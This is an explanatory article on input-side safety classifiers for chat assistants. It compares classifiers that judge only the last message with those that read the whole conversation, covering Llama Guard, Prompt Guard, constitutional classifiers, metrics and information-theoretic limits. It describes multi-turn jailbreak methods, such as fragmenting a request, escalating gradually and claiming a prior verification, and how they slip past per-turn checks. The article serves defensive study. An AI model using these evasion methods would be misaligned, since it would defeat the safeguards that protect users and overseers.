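# Input-side safety classifiers for language models: judging the last message or the whole conversation

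## What an input-side safety classifier is

An input-side safety classifier is a model that labels or scores what a user sends to a language model before the language model answers. Companies add these classifiers to chat assistants to keep them from helping with things like weapons or fraud. The assistant itself is usually trained to refuse such requests, and the classifier is a second check with a narrower job. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly released input-side classifier, describes that job as giving a first signal before any text is generated, alongside other safeguards. The classifier can therefore judge only the user's message and any earlier conversation, not the assistant's answer to that message. Many of these classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples to classify safety.

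Input-side safety classifiers differ in how much of a conversation they use. A last-message classifier uses only the newest user message, while a conversation-level classifier also uses earlier messages. The choice matters because a person can spread a prohibited request over several messages that each look ordinary alone.

### The path of a request

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, a user asks for a joke, the assistant tells one, and the user asks why it is funny. The language model could not answer the second request from that message alone, and OpenAI explains that each request is stateless, so the model retains nothing from the first. The application therefore either resends the earlier messages with the new one or has OpenAI store the conversation and refers to it by an identifier. Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation with every request.

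Each user or assistant message is one turn, and the history is everything before the newest user message. Any system that can hold a conversation keeps the history somewhere, so the text that a conversation-level classifier needs already exists when a new message arrives. However, Anthropic notes that a developer can write earlier assistant turns, so they may not have come from the model. A classifier behind an interface that allows this cannot assume that the assistant said what the history attributes to it.

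NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how NeMo Guardrails, a software library that sits between an application and the language model, processes a message. Input checks inspect the user's message before the application calls the model, and can allow, alter or reject it. Unless they reject it, the model writes a reply, which output checks can allow, edit or block before the user sees it. The library also has checks for retrieved documents and for the tools an assistant may use. In the joke example, the input classifier runs once on each of the two user messages, and the output classifier runs once on each reply.

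### Notation

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, use a notation that fits both kinds of classifier. A conversation is a sequence of turns

$$C = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T), \qquad x_t = (r_t, u_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the role (user or assistant) and $u_t$ is the text. The prefix $C_{\le t} = (x_1, \dots, x_t)$ is the conversation up to and including turn $t$. At turn $t$ the classifier produces a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the conversation is harmful. It raises an alarm when $p_t \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. The first alarm comes at

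$$\hat{t} = \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\},$$

and $\hat{t} = \infty$ if the score never reaches the threshold. On a harmful conversation, a smaller $\hat{t}$ means an earlier warning.

When the user asks why the joke is funny, the newest turn is $x_3$ and the history is $C_{\le 2}$. An input-side classifier computes scores only at user turns, here $p_1$ and $p_3$. A last-message classifier computes each score from one text, $p_t = f(u_t)$, while a conversation-level classifier uses the prefix, $p_t = f(C_{\le t})$. A last-message classifier must therefore give the same score to any two conversations that end with the same user message.

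### What the classifier reads, what it judges and what is blocked

A system that "checks the conversation" could be one whose classifier reads the whole conversation, one whose classifier judges the whole conversation, or one that will shut the whole conversation down. Developers decide each of these separately, and a product can combine them in almost any way.

Cost often determines how much of a conversation a classifier reads. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that submits only the latest user message to the safety check, and its documentation says this improves performance and lowers cost in long conversations. CrowdStrike, a security company, analyses only the messages added since the assistant's last reply and assumes that it has already analysed the rest. Hu and colleagues' detector reads a window, which is a fixed number of recent turns. It takes at most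 the 24 most recent turns, and at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. Sometimes the restriction is accidental. Drupal's bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* describes two checks in website software that receive the full chat history but inspect only the final message.

A classifier may judge whether the newest message is harmful, what the user is after, or whether the conversation as a whole has gone wrong. In one set-up in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), the classifier first states the user's underlying intent in one sentence and then labels the prompt harmful or safe. It does this from a single prompt, so judging intent does not require reading the history, although the guess can use only what that prompt contains. Hu and colleagues' detector gives one label to an entire dialogue.

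The safety of an exchange, meaning the request and reply together, can differ from the safety of the request. A harmful request followed by a refusal may well be a safe exchange. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) rates the user's input and the assistant's response separately, probably for this reason. An input-side classifier doesn't see the reply, so it can at best predict whether the exchange will be safe. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested such predictions on a corpus where 3.6% of the request-and-reply pairs were harmful. One fine-tuned classifier that saw only the prompt at test time caught 66.7% of the harmful pairs, and 45.9% of its alarms were correct. The paper cautions that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but it did not train one.

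The difference between what a classifier reads and what it judges is clearest in Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* can include several turns of conversation, followed by an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the role under review. When that role is the user, the developer must leave out the assistant's response. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original version, whose template also included the conversation but instructed the model to assess the user "in the above conversation". Meta added the restriction to the last message in the second version.

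The few added words change what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a user makes a prohibited request, receives a refusal, and then asks for a soup recipe. Labeling the user "unsafe" at the third turn is defensible under the 2023 wording but wrong under the later wording.

The history can also make an innocent-looking message unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating models in adversarial conversations, adapts the Llama Guard 3 prompt to account for this. The verdict still concerns the last message, but the instructions tell the guard model to consider where the user's requests are heading, and to treat a message that looks benign on its own as unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harm. *TRACE* runs this check on the assistant's replies, not on the user's input. Two classifiers can therefore both read every turn and judge only the newest one, but differ in how much weight they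 give the earlier turns.

Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, the documentation of a commercial screening service, gives a sensible argument for judging only new material. Some of the service's detectors read earlier messages as context, but it raises detections only on the latest interaction. Lakera reasons that the application should be alerted to a threat while it can still act, and not alerted again on every later call because the offending message is still in the history. A classifier that judged the whole conversation each time might keep refusing harmless requests because of one earlier harmful message. The weak point is the assumption that earlier screening has dealt with the earlier messages. That assumption holds for a message that was harmful when it arrived, but not for two messages that are harmful only in combination, unless the classifier recognises the combination when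 the second one arrives.

The classifier need not decide what the system blocks. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* documents a "detect-only" check, which returns a score from 0 to 1 and takes no action. The developer sets the threshold and chooses whether a high score leads to a block, a retry or human review. LiteLLM, software that routes requests to language models, has a separate setting for the action on a flagged message, with "block" as the default. In *TRACE*, a generic refusal replaces the flagged reply.

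No action the developer chooses can take back replies the user has already received. If the classifier first flags the conversation at turn 9, the system can withhold the reply at turn 10, but the user has already read the replies at turns 2, 4, 6 and 8. A classifier that correctly flags a long harmful conversation only at its last turn may therefore prevent little of the harm.

### Multi-turn jailbreaks

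A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model give help that its rules prohibit. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over several turns. Hu and colleagues model the user as adaptive, meaning that each new message can depend on everything in the conversation so far, including the assistant's replies. Unlike someone who sends a single message, a user who meets a refusal at turn 4 can try another approach at turn 5.

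Hu and colleagues assembled 48,339 jailbreak conversations to train their detector. About half (24,392) use a frame that makes the request seem legitimate, such as a profession, a scholarly purpose or a work of fiction. Another 14,825 escalate from an innocent or already dubious opening. In 4,657, the user keeps rephrasing a request that the assistant has refused. In 2,095, the user divides a harmful goal into smaller questions, none of which looks dangerous. In 903, a single adversarial message appears late in an otherwise benign conversation, and in 253, the final message tells the assistant to rework a harmless discussion into something harmful. Because the training set was curated, these proportions don't show how often people attempt each kind of jailbreak.

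Conversation history helps detect some attacks more than others. When one openly adversarial message appears in a benign conversation, a last-message classifier has all the information it needs, and a classifier that weighs the whole conversation could do worse, since most of what it reads is innocent. But when a user splits a harmful goal into small questions, the evidence is in how the questions fit together, and no single turn contains it. Evidence that depends on the order of turns and the relations between them is trajectory information, which a last-message classifier cannot access.

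Researchers also disagree about when a conversation counts as a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets mark any attempt, while others mark only attempts that led the assistant to produce prohibited content. Their own training data follow the second rule. If an input-side classifier stops an attempt that the assistant would have refused anyway, that is correct under the first definition but a false alarm under the second.

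### How to measure a classifier

Once the labels are settled, the usual measures are all calculated from counts of four outcomes. The numbers below are for an invented test on 1,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision is only 64% despite the low false-positive rate because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones nine to one, and it falls further as harmful conversations get rarer.

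F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.71 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures when they are far apart, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. As Google warns in its teaching material on machine learning, a model that always gives the common answer scores well when one class is rare. On the table above, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time.

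All of these figures are for a single threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Hu and colleagues found this tradeoff in real data in a comparison that used votes instead of a numerical score. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, examine each conversation from three angles: the user's intent, the potential harm and the presence of known jailbreak patterns. When any one positive verdict was enough for an alarm, recall was 47.1% and the false-positive rate was 5.8%. When two were required, recall fell to 37.0% and the false-positive rate to 3.2%.

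AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. According to Google's *Classification*, the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a harmful one) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful conversation scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

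That makes AUROC convenient for comparing two classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it doesn't show how many harmless users a given threshold would turn away. AUROC and every other measure also depend on whether the researchers counted messages or conversations, since a long harmless conversation gives a classifier many chances to raise a false alarm.

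## How a classifier judges a single message

Classifiers that judge single messages tend to follow one of two designs. A small encoder converts the message into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses it to calculate the probability that the message is unsafe. A guard model is a much larger language model that receives the message along with a written policy and generates its verdict as text. Meta publishes an encoder, Llama Prompt Guard, and a guard model, Llama Guard, and documents both in enough detail to show how each processes a message.

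### Small encoders

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes the larger of the two current Prompt Guard models. It has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft, as its base. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process in Linux, a routine question about stopping a program. An encoder of this type turns the question into a score in four steps.

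1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them.
2. The encoder gives each token a vector, then revises every vector in a series of layers, using the vectors of the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "kill" also carries information about "process" and "Linux".
3. A pooling step reduces the many vectors to one. The standard DeBERTa classifier takes the final vector of the opening marker, which by then carries information about the whole message, and passes it through one small layer.
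4. A linear layer converts the pooled vector $h$ into two raw scores, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and a standard formula turns these into a probability:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{malicious}}}}{e^{z_{\text{benign}}} + e^{z_{\text{malicious}}}}.$$

The model learns $W$ and $b$ in training. If the raw scores were 1 for "benign" and 3 for "malicious", $p$ would be 0.88. A developer would block that message with a threshold of 0.5 but let it through with a threshold of 0.9.

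The input is a string with no template around it. In an example from Meta's developer guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a message telling the model to ignore its instructions scores 1.000.

Prompt Guard should label a message malicious if it explicitly tries to override the language model's existing instructions, and Meta specifies that this applies even if the message is harmless. If a message asks for help with a weapon but doesn't try to override those instructions, Prompt Guard should label it benign. Meta presents Prompt Guard as a complement to filters for harmful content, and a developer who used it as the only input check would miss the most straightforward harmful requests.

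The model can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer messages into segments and scanning them in parallel. A message of 1,300 tokens would need three segments, each with its own score, and the natural rule is to flag the message if any score reaches the threshold. Scoring segments separately has the same weakness as scoring turns separately, because an attack spread across several segments may look harmless in each.

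Two classifiers with nearly the same AUROC can perform very differently at a threshold that a product might use. Meta compared two versions of Prompt Guard on a private benchmark, which it built from datasets it had not used in training. On English text, the first version had an AUROC of 0.987, and the 86-million-parameter model from the second version had 0.998. At thresholds where each flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that penalises extreme outputs on harmless prompts. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the benchmark is private, and Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to avoid detection.

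### Guard models

A guard model receives the Linux question as part of a longer prompt. Inan and colleagues built the prompt for the first Llama Guard from four parts:

- the policy, a numbered list of unsafe categories with a description of each
- the role to assess, which is either the user or the assistant
- the conversation
- the output format.

If the message is acceptable, the model should generate "safe". If not, it should generate "unsafe" and, on a new line, the codes of the categories the message violates.

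A language model generates text one token at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the first calculation already contains the verdict. The probability of "unsafe" at that point can serve as the score,

$$p = P(\text{first token} = \text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy}, u),$$

where $u$ is the message. Meta applied a threshold of 0.5 to this score when it tested Llama Guard 2. A developer who uses only the generated word gets roughly the same threshold, since the model normally outputs the more probable word. A developer who uses the probability can set a stricter or looser one, and can skip generating the category codes.

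Because the policy is in the prompt, a developer can change it without retraining the model. This isn't possible with an encoder like Prompt Guard, whose two labels and their meanings are fixed in training. But changing the prompt only works if the guard model applies the policy it is given instead of one it has memorised. To train for this, Inan and colleagues removed categories from the policy in some training examples that the message did not violate. In other examples, they removed every category the message did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so a violent message was labelled safe if the policy no longer mentioned violence. They also shuffled the category numbers. For Llama Guard 2, Meta had another language model rewrite the policy for existing examples so that the correct label flipped.

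This flexibility requires more computation. The first Llama Guard has 7 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the 86 million in Prompt Guard's encoder, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion.

### Which versions of Llama Guard judge only the last message

All four versions of the Llama Guard template have a place for a conversation, but from the second version on, Meta has restricted the classifier to judging only the last message. The wording below comes from Meta's template pages for the four versions.

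| Version | Parameters | Policy categories | What the model must assess | Example with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 billion | 6 | the role "in the above conversation" | no |
| 2 | 8 billion | 11 | "ONLY THE LAST" message from the role | no |
| 3 | 1, 8 or 11 billion | 13, plus 1 for the 8-billion model | "ONLY THE LAST" message from the role | yes |
| 4 | 12 billion | 14 | "ONLY THE LAST" message from the role | yes |

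In Meta's example for version 3, repeated for version 4, a user asks the colour of an apple and then of the sky, and the assistant answers each time. The model must assess only the assistant's last message, so the exchange about the apple can affect the verdict only as context.

For all four versions, Meta tells developers to leave out the assistant's response when they check user input. "Response" presumably means the reply to the message under review, but a developer could take it to mean every assistant turn and send the guard model only the user's messages. The apple example doesn't clarify this, because in it the guard model assesses the assistant.

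The software that calls a classifier can narrow the input further. Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* documents a wrapper for calling the model and lists the expected input as one user message and, optionally, one reply. An application that checks user messages through this wrapper uses Llama Guard as a last-message classifier, even though the model's template has room for the conversation history.

### Training on prompts labelled one at a time

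The first Llama Guard template covers the whole conversation, but the model's training examples contained no earlier turns. Inan and colleagues took conversations that Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness and kept only the first human message of each. One of Meta's language models then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team (specialists in attacking AI systems) labelled the prompt and the reply separately, giving each a category and a verdict of safe or unsafe.

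The resulting dataset had 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies, three quarters of them for training and the rest for evaluation. The red team judged 6,769 prompts and 7,447 replies unsafe. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about guns and illegal weapons and 89 about suicide or self-harm.

Training on such data adjusts the model to reduce a total error, which in its usual form is

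$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the score of prompt $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the label is harmful and 0 if it is not. A harmful prompt that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Each term depends on one prompt and its label. Nothing in this training rewards a model for connecting a message to an earlier one, so a guard model that does so must draw on what it learned before, as a general language model.

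A classifier also learns the policy of whoever labelled its training data. Meta built the training data for Llama Guard 2 by starting from the first version's examples and labelling them under 11 categories instead of 6. On Meta's internal test set, the new version has an F1 of 0.915 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%, while the first version has an F1 of 0.665. Meta attributes the first version's low score to the change of categories. The comparison therefore reflects how closely each model's policy matches the test more than how well either model interprets a message.

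Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% for English text. Those figures come from checks on the assistant's replies, so they don't show how well the classifier screens user messages. Meta gives no figures for input checks, but says that in some internal tests, filtering the input reduced safety violations more than filtering the output did, and also caused more refusals. According to Meta, this is because an input filter catches a problem before the language model responds, but also prevents the model from giving a safe answer to an unsafe prompt.

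### Generating training data from a constitution

Hand-labelling limits a training set to what people have time to read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead generated training data for Anthropic's classifiers from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not get help with. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals.

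A language model without safety training first writes requests that cover each category of the constitution. Automated steps then produce more requests by translating or paraphrasing these, or by adding known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks, and the researchers add ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms. Each request comes from a category that is either allowed or prohibited, so nobody needs to label it by hand. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new data.

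Anthropic's system has separate classifiers for input and output, which produce their scores in different ways. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. A template that describes the task surrounds the input, and the model gives its verdict by predicting the next token. The output classifier instead has a value head, an extra linear layer that turns the model's internal vector $h_k$ at token $k$ into a probability,

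$$p_k = \sigma(w \cdot h_k + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Sharma and colleagues chose this because users see a reply while the assistant is still writing it, so the system must be able to stop partway through. The value head provides a new probability after every token, and training pushes each of these towards the correct label for the finished reply. The user's message, by contrast, is complete when the input classifier receives it, so a single verdict is enough.

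The method can be applied to whole conversations as well as single messages. The template wraps "the entire input", some of the generated attacks span several turns, and the researchers set the thresholds partly on multi-turn conversations. A developer can use the same process to generate single prompts or whole dialogues.

To measure what each classifier contributes, Sharma and colleagues sampled attacks from a programme in which Anthropic had paid outsiders to break an early version of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and about 14% of the time against a safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The researchers suggest the rate was low even without classifiers because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

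The early version was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then trained a chemical-weapons version on smaller models, with a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests with both classifiers running, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% when the assistant had only its own safety training. Computing costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, where harmless users are most likely to resemble harmful ones.

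*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the approach to single prompts and to a much wider range of harms. Its constitution has 29 policies on harmful content and 17 on harmless content. Its developers divided these into 2,940 subcategories, from which they generated 1,259,451 prompts, 90 times the number of Inan and colleagues' labelled pairs. Of these prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are hard negatives (harmless but close to a prohibited topic), and 17% cover everyday subjects.

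The developers included hard negatives because a classifier can learn to react to words. If every training prompt that mentions an accelerant is about arson, the classifier will treat the word itself as evidence of harm and reject questions from fire investigators. The developers therefore gave each harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. They also put each harmful prompt and its counterpart together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model could score well on the test by recognising a topic it had seen in training.

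An early version of HaloGuard learned to use a prompt's language as a shortcut for judging harm, because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. It was almost certain that a Chinese sentence about the nice weather was unsafe. The developers fixed this by translating both the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts into 46 languages.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 0.909 across seven benchmarks of single prompts. It flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, has an F1 of 0.920 and flags 3.5% of harmless prompts. According to the developers, the smaller model outperforms every other open guard model they tested, including some more than 30 times its size.

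That ranking warrants caution because it comes from the developers' own tests. They modelled the style of their generated prompts partly on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, and four of the seven benchmarks come from those families. They kept the test prompts out of training, but the similarity in style may still have helped. All seven benchmarks also test single prompts, so a high average is not evidence of good performance on conversations.

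### The case for judging one message

A last-message classifier does no more work on a user's fiftieth message than on the first, if the messages are equally long. A classifier that rereads the whole conversation does more each time. When the user sends message number $k$, the conversation has $2k - 1$ turns, counting the assistant's replies. By message number $n$, the rereading classifier has processed

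$$1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + (2n - 1) = n^2$$

turns in total, and the last-message classifier has processed $n$. With turns of 200 tokens, that is 20,000 tokens against 2,000 after 10 user messages, and 500,000 against 10,000 after 50. Developers can avoid much of the repeated work by saving intermediate results from earlier turns, but then they have to store something for every open conversation.

Speed matters because the user waits if the application holds a message until the check finishes. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model classifies 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The smaller model, with 22 million parameters, takes 19.3 milliseconds and still catches 88.7% of English attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Some developers may not need a GPU. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for the first version, describes a model small enough to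 run without one before every call to a language model.

A last-message classifier also doesn't need to store earlier messages. Any server can check any message, in any order, without knowing which conversation it belongs to. A company that uses an outside screening service can send it one message at a time and keep the rest of the conversation to itself. Developers can sometimes write the assistant's earlier turns themselves, but forged turns cannot mislead a classifier that ignores them.

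Labelling is easier for much the same reason. Inan and colleagues' red team had to read one prompt and one reply to choose a label. Labelling a long conversation means reading all of it and, if the aim is an early warning, deciding at which turn it became harmful. Reasonable people may well disagree about the turn even when they agree that the conversation is harmful.

Each alarm from a last-message classifier is caused by a single message, so a reviewer can read that message, decide whether the alarm was correct, and add the example to the training data. HaloGuard outputs a policy category as well as a verdict, so an application can block one kind of request automatically and send another to a person. A mistake also has limited consequences for the user, because the classifier scores the next message separately.

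These are good reasons to check the newest message on its own, at least as a first step, but weaker reasons to ignore a history that the check already has. This happened in the AI module for Drupal, a system for building websites. The Drupal bug report describes two checks, one that searches for text patterns and one that keeps the chat to permitted topics. In the report's example, a user asks something that a check would normally catch, then sends a harmless follow-up, and the check passes the follow-up.

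If the same check was running when the first message in that example was sent, it should already have caught the problem. The example is a real failure when that message was never checked, for instance because the website's owner turned the check on in the middle of the conversation.

The report proposes either a new check that scans every user message or a setting that adds this scan to the existing checks. It lists choosing between them and writing the code as remaining tasks, and it records no fix. The new check would scan each message individually, so it would catch a harmful message that was missed earlier, but not a request that the user had split across several messages, each harmless by itself.

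## What the last message leaves out

People rarely restate their whole request in each message, so the last message may contain only a small part of what the user wants. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives an invented example. A user asks for a light laptop for travel, adds a budget of $900 and a need for good Linux support, and then writes, "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message mentions neither the budget nor laptops.

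Tannenbaum also searched the user messages in 8,133 real conversations for explicit wording about price, location, purpose and six other aspects of a request. In 50.3% of 670 conversations from a proprietary collection, at least one aspect came up earlier but not in the final message. The figure for 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public research dataset, was 44.8%. In the proprietary collection, the share rose from 36.5% of conversations with two user messages to 72.2% of those with five or more. Searching for wording doesn't show whether an earlier requirement still applied, so some of these omissions may not have mattered.

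Many later messages make sense alone. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified the later user messages in real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges, labeling 36.4% as new, self-contained requests and the rest as follow-ups. Both studies cover ordinary use, so they show how often the last message is incomplete, but not how often the missing context would reveal harm.

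### References, topics and fragments

In "Can you make it stronger?", the word "it" could refer to a cup of coffee, a cover letter or something the assistant should not help with. A last-message classifier has to score the question without the earlier message that shows which one the user means. Users also leave words out, as in "And for six people?" *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter* (2019) reports that, in 2,000 Chinese social media conversations, 33.5% of messages contained a word that referred back, 52.4% omitted something, and 29.7% did neither.

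A last-message classifier also can't tell whether a message continues a topic or starts a new one. If the user has moved on to something unrelated, an earlier worrying message should probably count for less. But a gradual change of topic can be evidence of harm. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe "intent drift", where a conversation starts with routine help and moves in small steps towards a prohibited goal. Suppose an employee asks what the company's expense policy covers, then which receipts it requires, and then how often anyone checks them. An auditor might well ask the last question, but the order of the three makes a dishonest purpose somewhat more likely.

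Some requests are harmful only in combination. A user might ask separately about a private person's employer, neighbourhood and working hours. Each answer may be innocuous, but together they let the user work out where to find that person. Mishra and colleagues call this "aggregation leakage", and use "fragmentation" for the related case where a user splits a prohibited procedure into acceptable questions.

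Mishra and colleagues, who count a user message and its reply as one turn, define this kind of failure by three conditions. The conversation as a whole violates the policy, a classifier $g$ that scores each turn alone never reaches its threshold $\tau$, and a classifier $G$ that also uses the earlier turns does reach its threshold $\theta$:

$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \ge \theta.$$

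This definition depends on the choice of single-turn classifier $g$. If a developer improves $g$ or lowers its threshold, some conversations no longer meet the definition. The definition therefore describes what a particular classifier misses, which may include conversations that a better classifier could catch from the last message alone.

### Refusals, replies and claims

When a user rewords a request that the assistant has already refused, a last-message classifier treats it as a first attempt. The earlier refusal is useful evidence because some attackers keep rephrasing until the assistant complies. But honest users also repeat refused requests. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,970 conversations from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. After an unhelpful reply, the simulated user might explain the purpose, object to the refusal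 or reword the request. The researchers chose these moves, so the conversations can't show how often real users make them. They do show that a repeated request is ambiguous. A classifier that treated every repetition as an attack would penalise people the assistant had misunderstood.

The assistant's replies contain evidence that the user's messages lack. In one real conversation from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." Only the assistant's list shows which reference the user means, so a classifier that kept all the user's messages but dropped the replies could not identify what the complaint was about.

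The assistant's replies also show how much help the user has already received. Suppose two users send identical messages, ending with a request for "the last part". If the assistant has refused the first user every time but given the second most of a prohibited procedure, only the second is one answer away from completing it. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, similarly argues that a partly helpful reply is rarely a violation by itself but signals that the conversation is moving towards harm.

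A user may also claim that an earlier step took place. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) gives an example from Parloa, a company whose AI agents handle phone calls. A caller says that a supervisor has already verified their identity and asks for the full Social Security number on file. The request would be reasonable if the claim were true, but the wording of the message doesn't show whether it is. A classifier with the call history can look for the verification.

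This works only if the classifier distinguishes the caller's account of events from the system's record. Parloa's guard model receives a transcript in which software marks the agent's replies and summaries of tool calls as trusted, and everything from the caller as untrusted. In the company's own tests, a structured format with these markers improved detection of role-switching callers by 11.6 percentage points over a plain format. The role-switching callers that the model still missed tended to mention a past step in ordinary speech. The record must also be complete, because a missing verification proves little if a supervisor verified the caller through another channel.

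Earlier messages can also show that a suspicious-looking message is harmless. "What's the quickest way to kill them?" is a gardening question if the previous message was about slugs on lettuces. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat between players on a gaming platform, notes that the same message can be benign or unsafe depending on the messages around it. Its researchers therefore grouped messages into blocks of 50 lines before labelling them.

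Innocent explanations are harder to assess when the user offers them only after a refusal. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. Such explanations are always true in the benchmark, but in real use a dishonest user can write the same sentence. Even the true explanations led to more harmful replies. Zheng and colleagues had a language model rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5 and compared the worst reply in each conversation with the first. For all 14 assistants they tested, the rating increased more when the user clarified than when the user didn't. With clarification, the increase ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points. The mention of slugs is better evidence of innocence because it came before any refusal.

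### What no last-message classifier can recover

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar et al., 2026) argues that many current defences assume the current turn contains enough information to judge safety, and that multi-turn jailbreaks prove this wrong. Information theory can describe what a classifier loses when the assumption is false.

Let $Y$ be the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), $u$ the newest message and $H$ the history. The mutual information $I(Y; u)$ is the average amount by which knowing $u$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, measured in bits. A standard identity, the chain rule, splits the information in the whole conversation into two parts:

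$$I(Y; H, u) = I(Y; u) + I(Y; H \mid u).$$

The term $I(Y; u)$ is all the information about $Y$ available to a last-message classifier, and $I(Y; H \mid u)$ is what the history adds once the message is known. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if the probability of harm, given the message, is the same whatever came before. When it is positive, $u$ alone carries less information about $Y$ than the conversation does. A larger model or more training data can't recover the missing information, because no calculation on $u$ can produce information about $Y$ that $u$ doesn't contain.

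Whether the history adds information depends on what the label means. If the label is based only on the wording of the newest message, then $u$ determines $Y$ and the history adds nothing. If it is based on whether the user is pursuing a prohibited goal, the history will usually matter.

Less information doesn't always mean more mistakes. A classifier that knew the exact probabilities would make the fewest errors by flagging a message whenever harm was more likely than not. Its error rate with $u$ alone would be

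$$e_u = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{P(Y=1 \mid u),\; P(Y=0 \mid u)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all messages. Replacing $u$ with the pair $(H, u)$ gives the lowest error rate with the history, $e_{H,u}$. This is lower than $e_u$ only if the history sometimes moves the probability of harm from one side of 50% to the other, so that the best decision changes. If it moves the probability from 2% to 10%, or from 70% to 99%, the classifier becomes better informed but makes the same decision.

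In an extreme case, the last message carries no information about whether the conversation is harmful. Suppose a user names one of two substances in an earlier message and one in the newest message, with each substance equally likely both times. The substances are dangerous only when combined, so the conversation is harmful exactly when the two names differ. Whichever substance the newest message names, the chance of harm is 50%, so a last-message classifier can do no better than guess. The two messages together provide the full bit of information about the label, so a classifier that reads both need never make a mistake.

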